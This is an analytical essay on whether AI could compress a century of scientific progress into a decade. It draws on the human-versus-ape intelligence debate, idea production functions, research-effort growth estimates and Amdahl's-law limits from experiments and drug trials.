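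Doublings of output are an imperfect measure of technology, however, partly because many of them come from population growth. Population rose from about 4 million to 7.7 billion over the same period, which accounts for almost 11 of the 15.5 doublings. Technology made that increase possible, but two farmers with identical ploughs don't have twice the technology of one. Kremer's equation can be used to roughly separate technology from population. If its crowding parameter a is two-thirds, technology doubled only about eight times. With a steady population, output would have to double about eight times to match that, which would take about 22 years at 30% growth instead of 41.

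The $400 figure also leaves out many inventions. The series assumes that early people always lived at subsistence, so a better pot or a warmer coat affects the series only if it helped more people survive. The same is true of writing and the wheel.

The measure is just as hard to interpret when projected into the future. After another 15.5 doublings, the world would produce about $340 million a year for each of ten billion people. Nobody could use that many of today's goods, so most of the output would have to be things that don't exist yet or go to someone other than humans. Roodman suggests, half seriously, that a future measure of output might include the welfare of artificial minds.

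New kinds of goods already make it hard to compare economic output with the past. Economists make these comparisons using the prices of the same goods at different dates, but many of the most valuable goods did not exist at the earlier date. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infected abscess in 1836. Antibiotics would probably have saved him, but they had not yet been developed.

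## Does the rise of humans show what a more intelligent inventor could do?

Economic records can't show what a more intelligent inventor would achieve, because everyone in them had a human brain. Some writers on AI therefore compare humans with other apes. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that "we landed on the Moon and they didn't". He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with a similar comparison, attributing a great leap in human ability to fairly minor changes in the brain's size and organisation.

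Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. The human brain differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's.
2. That difference is why humans invent so much more than chimpanzees do.
3. Another gain in intelligence of about the same size would have about the same effect.
4. AI can make that gain.

If all four are true, AI could outpace human inventors by as much as humans outpace apes. The century-in-a-decade claim requires less than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely mostly on AI that matches human researchers and runs in enormous numbers, whereas the ape argument is about inventors better than any human. Yudkowsky thinks ability matters more than numbers. Given a fixed amount of computing power, he expects better-designed minds to achieve more than a larger number of ordinary ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work.

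### How different is a human brain?

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning the ways a brain processes information, rather than to size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he thinks our ancestors would have become human much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough. Neanderthals may even have had larger brains than we do.

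It is hard to say whether the change in human brains was modest. Anatomists can measure a brain's volume, but nobody knows how to measure how much two brains' algorithms differ. If the algorithms changed a lot, the human case shows only that a large gain in intelligence had a large effect.

Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky on this subject for years, accepts that the change was modest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says research on human uniqueness traces language and culture to several modest improvements rather than to a clear difference in brain architecture. Evidence of an important architectural difference between humans and other primates could change his mind.

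Yudkowsky has a good argument that extra intelligence helped hominins survive and have children. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been clever enough for their way of life, a more efficient brain would have let them do the same thinking with less tissue, and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew, so additional thinking must have kept helping. But stone tools changed very little during much of that growth, so the additional thinking did much less for invention.

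### A human brain is not enough

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, so our species spent about 96% of its history without farms.

Those early people probably weren't much less intelligent than we are. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia around 50,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. Children from every population today can grow up to be surgeons or pilots, so the necessary abilities are almost certainly older than farming. Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but he expects much of that change to involve things like digesting milk and wheat.

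Henrich, who proposed the model of skill loss in Tasmania, credits cumulative culture instead. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people succeed by inheriting techniques and are not especially good at working things out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. Burke and Wills copied the Yandruwandha by eating nardoo, a fern, but seem to have missed some of the steps that make it safe. Both died that winter. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

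A 2007 experiment supports Henrich's view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they scored about twice as high on social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees on both kinds of test, but they have had decades to learn from other people.

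Hanson, like Henrich, attributes the rise of humans to culture that builds up over time. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he argues that chimpanzees have some culture, but too little for it to accumulate, and that humans crossed that threshold with the help of language and hands that were free to use what they learned. On his account, this made the population that humans could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger.

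Simple arithmetic shows how such a threshold could arise. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten generations on average. At 95% it lasts about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the step from 90% to 95% to argue that culture may become useful quite abruptly as animals get better at learning. A commenter there objects that some skills are easier to copy than others (catching a fish is simpler to teach than building a house), so the number of skills a group can keep might rise gradually.

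The arithmetic also makes intelligence and culture look less like rival explanations. A small improvement in the brain could have made people slightly better learners, and that could have been enough for culture to take off. Humans needed both the brain and the culture. Yudkowsky argues that even if someone could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years.

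### Brains and tools that changed each other

We can't separate the two causes using the fossil record either. Key describes several ways hominins' bodies and culture may have shaped each other, including through food. Tools let hominins cut up meat and pound tough plants, so they could manage with smaller teeth and guts. Richer food and a smaller gut left more energy for a larger brain, which allowed more complicated hunting and perhaps better tools. *Homo erectus* had a larger brain, smaller teeth and a smaller gut than earlier hominins, as this account predicts, but the fossils don't show which change came first.

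Key finds the same difficulty in the hand and calls it a "chicken and egg" problem. One *Homo erectus* hand bone, about 1.42 million years old, has a small projection that steadies the base of the middle finger under heavy loads. Hominins may have needed that projection before they could make hand-axes. Or they may have made hand-axes for more than 300,000 years before it evolved, while those with steadier hands did better.

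Practice can also change a brain within one lifetime. Hecht and colleagues, whose work Key discusses, taught modern people to make stone tools and found that the training changed connections in their brains. People with certain differences in brain wiring also made better hand-axes, so natural selection could have acted on those differences. Key acknowledges that much of this account is still conjecture, and archaeologists have no Stone Age DNA to test it properly.

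Methods of teaching changed too. Colagè and d'Errico found that new cultural traits developed together with more elaborate ways of passing them on, and they identify the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago as crucial for modern language. They also point out that a group can improve its teaching without genetic change.

The ape argument lacks a measurement of how much intelligence alone contributes to invention. To get one, we would need a period when hominins became more intelligent while their tools, diet and teaching stayed the same, and no such period is known.

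### Could the same thing happen twice?

If most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold, it may have been a one-time gain. People can already talk, write and build on each other's work, so an AI that did these things somewhat better might be only somewhat more inventive.

Yudkowsky's main reply to this objection is that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. We share it slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another. He admits that going from sharing nothing to sharing a little might still matter more than all the later steps together. As evidence against that, he notes that the printing press, which improved an ability people already had, came before the Industrial Revolution. This is weak evidence, because the Chinese had been printing for about a thousand years before Newcomen built his steam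 engine, and the Industrial Revolution had many other possible causes.

He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold. Humans can't enlarge their own brains or rewrite how they work, but a computer program might be able to do both. That is a sensible reason to expect further gains, but we can't estimate their size from it.

### What natural selection rewarded

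Christiano makes a different objection in a passage that Ngo quotes. He argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees who survived and reproduced as chimpanzees, not those who were good at technology, science or passing on culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better inventors, but nothing led evolution to make those changes earlier.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Ngo, compares this to a student who spends years on physics and then needs some abstract algebra. The student learns the algebra quickly because of all that practice. Someone who measured only algebra would see a sudden leap, although the student's abilities had been growing steadily.

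Companies build AI systems to be useful and test whether they are. Christiano expects them to find the simple, valuable changes as they go, and so expects AI to become a good inventor gradually. The human take-off, by contrast, was sudden partly because evolution had not been selecting for invention beforehand.

Ngo is unsure. He considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture and gives each a rough probability of being the most important. He puts 45% on the explanation closest to Christiano's, that natural selection does little to favour culture because, for example, a speaker gains nothing without a listener. He puts 40% on culture being of little use until animals have other skills, and 15% on cultural skills being too complicated to evolve easily. If either of the last two is right, AI might also improve abruptly, even with developers looking for progress. Ngo imagines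 breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in the human case, while Ngo leans slightly the other way.

Christiano's objection is mainly about how suddenly AI would become useful. It doesn't show that a much more intelligent AI would be a poor inventor, and Ngo notes that even the gradual change Christiano expects would be much faster than any mainstream forecast predicts.

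### What AI inherits

Early humans had to build up their culture from almost nothing, while developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of existing human writing. An AI system therefore starts past the threshold that early humans crossed, and can't gain from crossing it again.

Human progress sped up when people began to keep what others had learned instead of losing it when each person died. AI developers already keep what their systems learn in training and can build on it in the next version. This weakens a common version of the ape argument, which Pope sets out and rejects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In that version, evolution slowly produced human brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could change them, and AI training would similarly produce something that learns far faster than training can improve it.

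AI has advantages that no early human had. Each new scientist has to relearn what others already know, whereas every copy of a trained AI system starts with everything the original learned. Developers can also add a skill to the system and give it to every later copy. But what one copy discovers while working on a problem reaches the others only if that copy leaves them notes or the developers retrain the system.

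AI gets much less of the knowledge that people never write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that no group succeeded using only published papers and other written instructions. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Colagè and d'Errico similarly suggest that trial and error works best when somebody guides the learner, as in an apprenticeship.

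Yudkowsky thinks that whole scientific traditions may depend on this kind of knowledge. He observed in 2013 that China produced more PhDs than any other country but did not yet dominate technological progress. He suggests this may be because countries know how to train PhDs but not how to produce good scientists, who mostly learn from other good scientists.

An AI mathematician could do well without unwritten knowledge, since nearly all of a proof is written down. An AI chemist who had read every paper might still not know why a particular reaction keeps failing, even when a laboratory technician could quickly explain it. AI systems could learn some of this unwritten knowledge by working alongside people, but only as fast as the laboratory work proceeds.

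### Does intelligence get harder to improve?

Even if greater intelligence would greatly speed up invention, AI systems still have to become that intelligent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they could improve themselves fast enough for long enough. He criticises the idea that AI systems will make themselves more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for instance, the first doubling takes seven and a half months. Just before the end of month 18 the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and at the end of that month the curve shoots up to infinity.

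Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough because rapid growth often levels off, as world population growth did soon after von Foerster's forecast. He also expects each improvement to take more research effort than the last, as in Jones's variant of Kremer's model. Economists call this the fishing-out effect, because someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first.

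Thorstad gives computer chips as an example. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept up this pace only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold. Many forecasters expected the doubling to end soon anyway, and others thought it already had.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains two possible replies. One is that evolution shows no sign that each improvement in intelligence was much harder than the last. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, took only 1.8 million. If improvements had been getting much harder, the second step should have taken longer. But he concedes that nobody can show that the two steps were equally large, and natural selection may have favoured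 intelligence more strongly over time. The record also doesn't show how hard it is to go beyond human intelligence.

In his better reply, he accepts that improvements get harder but asks whether they get harder fast enough. If the researchers who design chips are programs running on chips, each improvement adds to the research effort, much as in the loop Alexander describes.

Thorstad's figures provide a test of this. Chips doubled in capacity between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, so the eighteenfold rise in research effort works out at about 14% more effort per doubling. If AI programs did all the research, each doubling of computing power could double their effort, far more than the 14% increase needed. After a doubling that took 24 months, the next would take about 14. In this example, fishing out slows the feedback but doesn't stop it.

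The calculation assumes that twice as much computing power produces twice as much useful research, and that companies can build new chip factories as fast as AI can design the chips. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. In a field where each advance takes much more effort than the last, progress could slow even with AI researchers.

Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against growth in intelligence that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. He treats weaker claims about AI and the economy separately, as highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A tenfold speed-up that lasts ten years would require a great deal of extra research effort, but that effort would not have to keep growing forever.

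## How could AI fit a century of research into a decade?

Thorstad's objection still allows for a large but temporary speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could supply enough research effort to produce one. They estimate how fast AI research effort would grow after it matched that of all human researchers, then compare this with the growth needed to fit a century of progress into ten years.

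They use "research effort" to mean the amount of thinking that goes into research. They measure AI's contribution by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match it.

### How fast could AI research effort grow?

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort was growing about 4% a year and AI research effort about 25-fold a year. Each year, AI companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running their models, and running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power as before. Multiplying these gives the 25-fold figure, because the companies could run about 25 times as many copies as a year earlier.

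The second figure is based partly on falling prices. In late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a slightly better model could do it for about four cents. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that better software alone doubles efficiency about every six months, or quadruples it each year. With 2.5 times as much computing power, that would mean ten times as many copies each year, not 25. The difference is partly because MacAskill and Moorhouse also count the benefits of larger training runs. They leave out some improvements that developers make after the main training, which could raise their figure to 75-fold.

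Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that once AI does all the work of AI research, this automated workforce would grow 100-fold "over months or years". This newer estimate is too vague to distinguish between the three growth rates, because growing 100-fold would take 17 months at 25-fold a year, two years at tenfold and nearly three years at fivefold.

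Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading AI company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more of it to run than today's systems do. MacAskill and Moorhouse had imagined starting with 100,000, compared with about ten million human researchers worldwide.

When AI will catch up is less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could happen well before their two decades are up. In 2025, they extended a trend to estimate that AI would be able to do many month-long thinking tasks within three to six years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, near the early end of that range. But AI research is done mostly on computers, so it may be much easier to automate than chemistry or medicine.

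Growth of 25-fold a year can't last indefinitely, so MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two scenarios for the decade after AI catches up.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | Doubles each year |
| Efficiency of the software | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Computing power for running AI | Doubles each year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
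| Total increase over ten years | Ten million-fold | A hundred trillion-fold |

(Their text later gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to about ten million, as in their own table.)

Even the conservative scenario makes some optimistic assumptions. It assumes that electricity shortages stop training runs from growing, yet the computing power for running AI grows a thousandfold. Both could happen, because the chips in a training run have to work together, while copies of a trained model can run anywhere. But companies would still have to build and power an enormous number of chips.

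### How many ideas does extra effort produce?

A ten-million-fold increase in effort would not make progress ten million times faster. To estimate how much faster it would be, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of ideas already found:

new ideas per year = α × S^λ × A^(1 − β)

S is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, or level of technology, and α is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

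growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the stepping-on-toes effect. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so twice as many of them may produce less than twice as much. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 68%, and multiplying effort by 100 multiplies the growth rate by about 32.

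The power β (beta) sets the strength of the fishing-out effect, and there is no effect when β is zero. Kremer's simple model is the case where λ is one and β is zero.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the main source of evidence on β. In it, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided it by skilled workers' wages to estimate how many researchers it could have paid for. Since chips kept improving at the same rate, each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to that rate by the end.

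The measured increase in research effort depends on which spending counts as chip research. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold increase when they counted only the share of each company's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold increase with a broader definition.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found the same pattern in most of the areas it examined. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and also declined in more than 85% of the companies studied. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has slowed. Nintil, a blog, mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that used the same method and found a similar decline outside the United States.

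MacAskill and Moorhouse take a β of 2.4 from the American figures, which means that each time technology doubles, the next 1% gain takes about nine times as much research effort. Chips are a much easier case despite the 18-fold figure, because each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last.

Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, objects in a note to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. The latest doubling of chip density added tens of millions of times as much density as the first, so it isn't surprising that it took more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection makes little difference to the argument about AI, because a century of progress at the recent pace is itself exponential growth.

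*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It found that American companies now get more patents, on average, for a given amount of research than they used to. Companies whose patents grow faster tend to have faster productivity growth, and this link has stayed fairly steady for four decades. But the part of productivity growth that patents don't account for has declined.

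Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents. But if Fort and colleagues are right, a β based on the whole economy overstates how much harder ideas are getting to find, because the slowdown has other causes. AI researchers would then find useful ideas more easily than the model predicts, but more research would not remove those other causes.

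The essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that this improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty over the long run. That fits the long acceleration since the Stone Age, though not the last fifty years in the United States.

### How much research would a century of progress take?

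The calculation is simplest if we assume that researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). The level of technology in the equation then depends only on the total amount of research ever done. If research effort has always grown by 4% a year, that total equals 25 years of work at today's level. Another century of 4% growth would make the total 55 times as large, adding about 1,340 years of work at today's level.

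To do all this in ten years, the world's research effort would have to average 134 times today's level. If effort grew steadily from its present level, it would have to be about 900 times higher by the end of the decade.

The general version follows from the same equation, although MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give it in this form. If effort used to grow at rate n and now grows at rate m for T years, a century of progress requires:

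1 + (n/m) × (e^(λmT) − 1) = e^(100λn)

Here e is about 2.718, the constant used to calculate continuous growth. The left side is the growth in total research over the accelerated period, after allowing for duplication. The right side is the same measure over an ordinary century. β drops out because ideas becoming harder to find slows progress in both periods.

With n at 4% and T at ten years, the requirement depends only on λ. The table also shows how many years of progress at the recent pace each scenario would fit into a decade.

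| λ | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in the conservative scenario | Progress in the aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900-fold | 310 years | 700 years |
| 0.75 | 2,700-fold | 280 years | 660 years |
| 0.6 | 8,500-fold | 250 years | 620 years |

To fit a century of research into a decade, research effort would have to grow 2 to 2.5-fold a year, at most about half the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. They estimate that this scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress.

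There is no agreed value of λ. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication matters more when research expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, which is a reason to use a low value for AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to a fall in researchers' average ability as more people join, because the most able people tend to become researchers first. Copies of an AI researcher would all be equally able, so λ could be closer to one.

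MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, less than a quarter of the 2,700-fold in the table for the same λ. They used a shortcut in which effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, making progress ten times faster, and then grows by 40% a year to maintain that pace. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by 29, and 21.5 times 29 is about 620.

The shortcut understates the requirement for two reasons. First, a century of 4% growth multiplies effort by about 50, not 29, which raises the requirement to roughly 1,100-fold. Second, if effort has to build up gradually instead of jumping, the early years contribute little and the last ones must make up for it, which accounts for the rest of the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem with the jump and say that effort would have to double every year, a thousandfold increase over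 the decade. By the formula above, that would produce about 80 years of progress, so their estimate is fairly close.

They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold as a precaution, because research also needs experiments and equipment. In a note, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, and assume that physical inputs don't grow at all. Under these assumptions, the formula requires an increase of about 80,000-fold, which is eight times the 10,000-fold figure but less than a hundredth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

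Most of the increase in research effort is needed because ideas get harder to find (the fishing-out effect). If they didn't, a 120-fold increase would be enough at a λ of 0.75.

A bigger doubt is whether λ stays constant as research effort grows. Nobody has seen effort rise ten-million-fold, and at some point another researcher may have nothing useful to do until the others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a more pessimistic version of the model, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster. They acknowledge that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" when this version also accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

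Even without the fishing-out effect, in which new ideas become harder to find, the decade would produce about 70 years of progress, short of a century. Research effort reaches its full size only at the end of the decade, so the average speed-up over the ten years is about sevenfold.

### What if AI improves itself?

In the aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. It could be much faster than a loop that includes chips, since nobody has to build a factory.

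Many technologies help people improve them without setting off runaway progress. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, presumably helped Xerox's engineers work a little faster, but it didn't lead to ever-faster progress in photocopiers. This kind of feedback loop sustains itself only if each improvement raises research effort by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one.

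Forethought explains the condition with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling requires only three papers and the third requires 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which is impossible in the same way as the infinity in von Foerster's curve.

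Progress speeds up if each doubling of the software takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Researchers usually express this with a number r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research done on it doubles, so the dividing line is an r of one. In terms of the idea production function, r is λ divided by β. For technology as a whole, r is only about 0.3, because the research needed rises about ninefold with each doubling. For chips, r is about five.

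Software seems to fall in between. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Its overall guess is between 1 and 4, which it then lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made past software improvements while their computing power was growing rapidly, and in a pure software loop they would have only their existing chips. Chan and colleagues report newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

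It is unclear whether a lack of computing power would stop the loop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and found in their main analysis that extra thinking can largely make up for scarce computing power. But the result holds only if researchers can learn from small experiments. If they have to test ideas on models as large as the best ones, a lack of computing power could limit progress however many AI researchers there are.

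MacAskill and Moorhouse give the software loop roughly even odds, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. The conservative scenario has no loop, and its fivefold annual growth is still more than enough. It assumes, however, that software becomes 10,000 times more efficient over the decade, even though training runs have stopped growing. If software stopped improving too, the yearly doubling of computing power would be the only source of growth, and the formula would give about 80 years of progress instead of 280.

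### What if people still have to do part of the work?

The result depends much more on the assumption, which MacAskill and Moorhouse state openly, that AI can fully replace human researchers. They measure AI research effort in human equivalents, so they treat ten million times as many copies as ten million times as much research. This holds only if the copies can do every kind of thinking that research requires.

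Suppose instead that every research project needs a fixed mix of tasks, and that people spend a tenth of their working time on tasks that AI can't do. These might include judging which results to trust or choosing which problems to study. If AI did everything else instantly, human researchers could spend all their time on the remaining tenth and finish ten times as many projects, but adding more copies of the AI wouldn't increase that number.

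The table applies the same equation to this case, with a λ of 0.75. It assumes that AI takes over the other tasks immediately and that the number of human researchers keeps growing by 4% a year.

| Share of the work that only people can do | Immediate rise in effort | Progress in 10 years | Progress in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 36 years | 74 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 83 years | 130 years |
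| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 140 years | 185 years |

AI could fit a century of progress into a decade only if people were needed for no more than about half a percent of the work. Even if AI did 90% of a researcher's job, progress would be less than four times as fast as it is now.

This example is stricter than real research, in which people can often find a way around a missing skill. The share of tasks that need people would also fall as AI improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with both features. Its tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. Better technology both makes AI cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI alone can't remove a human bottleneck, so a forecast based only on the number of copies omits the effect of that shrinking share.

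MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably reply that AI researchers might also do things no person can, such as master many fields at once or work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. Their example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that it produced in one year what would have taken scientists 80 years using experiments. But predicting shapes is only one step in understanding a disease or developing a drug, and speeding it up 80-fold does not speed up the other steps.

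### Could the model stretch to the whole of history?

In the aggressive scenario, with a λ of 0.75, technology improves about 3,800-fold in ten years, or nearly 12 doublings. The rough method based on Kremer's equation gives about eight doublings since people began to farm and, if Hanson's figure for the growth of foraging societies is right, about five before that. The total since the first stone tools would then be about 13 doublings, only slightly more than the aggressive scenario produces in a decade.

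In theory, the model can produce growth close to what the whole-history claim describes, at least if "as large" means multiplying technology by as much again. Doing so over thirty years would require research effort to triple every year, increasing nearly 300 trillion-fold in total. The conservative scenario brings only about five doublings in its decade.

This calculation is very weak support for the claim because it applies the equation far outside the range of the evidence behind it. MacAskill and Moorhouse take β from data on the years 1930 to 2015. At the growth rate they assume, technology improved less than threefold in that time, while 13 doublings would improve it about 8,000-fold. Nobody knows whether ideas would keep getting harder to find at the same rate, or whether that many improvements are physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't make the claim themselves. They only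 say in a note that, if a century in a decade is an understatement, the great ideas of the last thousand years might be a better comparison.

The whole-history claim is also far more sensitive to any work that people still have to do. If people were needed for 1% of research, a decade would still bring 83 years of progress under the model, close to the century claimed. But thirty years would bring only about 130 years of progress, or a little more than two of the 13 doublings.

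## Which parts of invention cannot be hurried?

Even if AI could do all the thinking that research requires, researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow, equipment to arrive and patients to recover. The more of a project's time is spent on such waiting, the less AI can speed it up.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a project's time by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by:

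speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that there is a limit to how much adding processors to a computer can speed up a program. A ten-month project might consist of eight months of thinking and two months of waiting. If AI thinks 100 times faster, the eight months shrink to two or three days, but the project still takes just over two months.

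| Share of time that AI can speed up | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible unless AI can compress at least 90% of the time a project takes.

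Few drugs come close to that. Imatinib, a pill for one kind of leukaemia, moved unusually quickly. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy developed it in 1992, doctors gave it to the first patient in June 1998, and American regulators approved it in May 2001. Nearly three of those nine years came after the first dose. If AI had done all the earlier work instantly, the whole project would have been about three times faster. Even that overstates the possible speedup, because the earlier work included safety tests on animals. Most drugs spend longer in trials. If a drug takes five years to find and prepare, and then the seven to eight years that Amodei gives for the approval process, instant discovery makes the project less than twice as fast.

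Mathematics is very different. In 1986 Andrew Wiles began working on Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. He announced a proof in 1993, a referee found a gap in it, and Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. A journal published the proof in May 1995. Only about eight of the project's 106 months came after the repair, and much of that time went to checking, which is also thinking. Removing all the time before the repair would make the project 13 times faster.

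These limits apply to a single project, and a field can speed up by more if it runs many projects at once. If companies started developing ten times as many drugs a year, and each still took 12 years, doctors would eventually get ten times as many new drugs a year. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that fixed lags of a few years would delay, but not prevent, a decade with a century's worth of progress. This applies to independent projects, but if researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug, and each trial takes three years, they can complete only three rounds in a decade.

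### What else limits intelligence?

Amodei treats intelligence as one ingredient among several. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is short of data may gain little from cleverer scientists. He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
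- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

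Amodei expects that AI will eventually find ways around most of these limits, but not around physical laws. For example, AI might invent a test on cells in a dish to replace a slower one on live animals.

Kevin Kelly is more doubtful in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

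This is a good argument against instant progress, but Kelly accepts that AI would significantly speed up discovery. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly expects artificial researchers to increase research output greatly, but only in the thinking part of the work, and leaves open how much extra computing power would help with experiments in each field. None of this rules out a tenfold speed-up.

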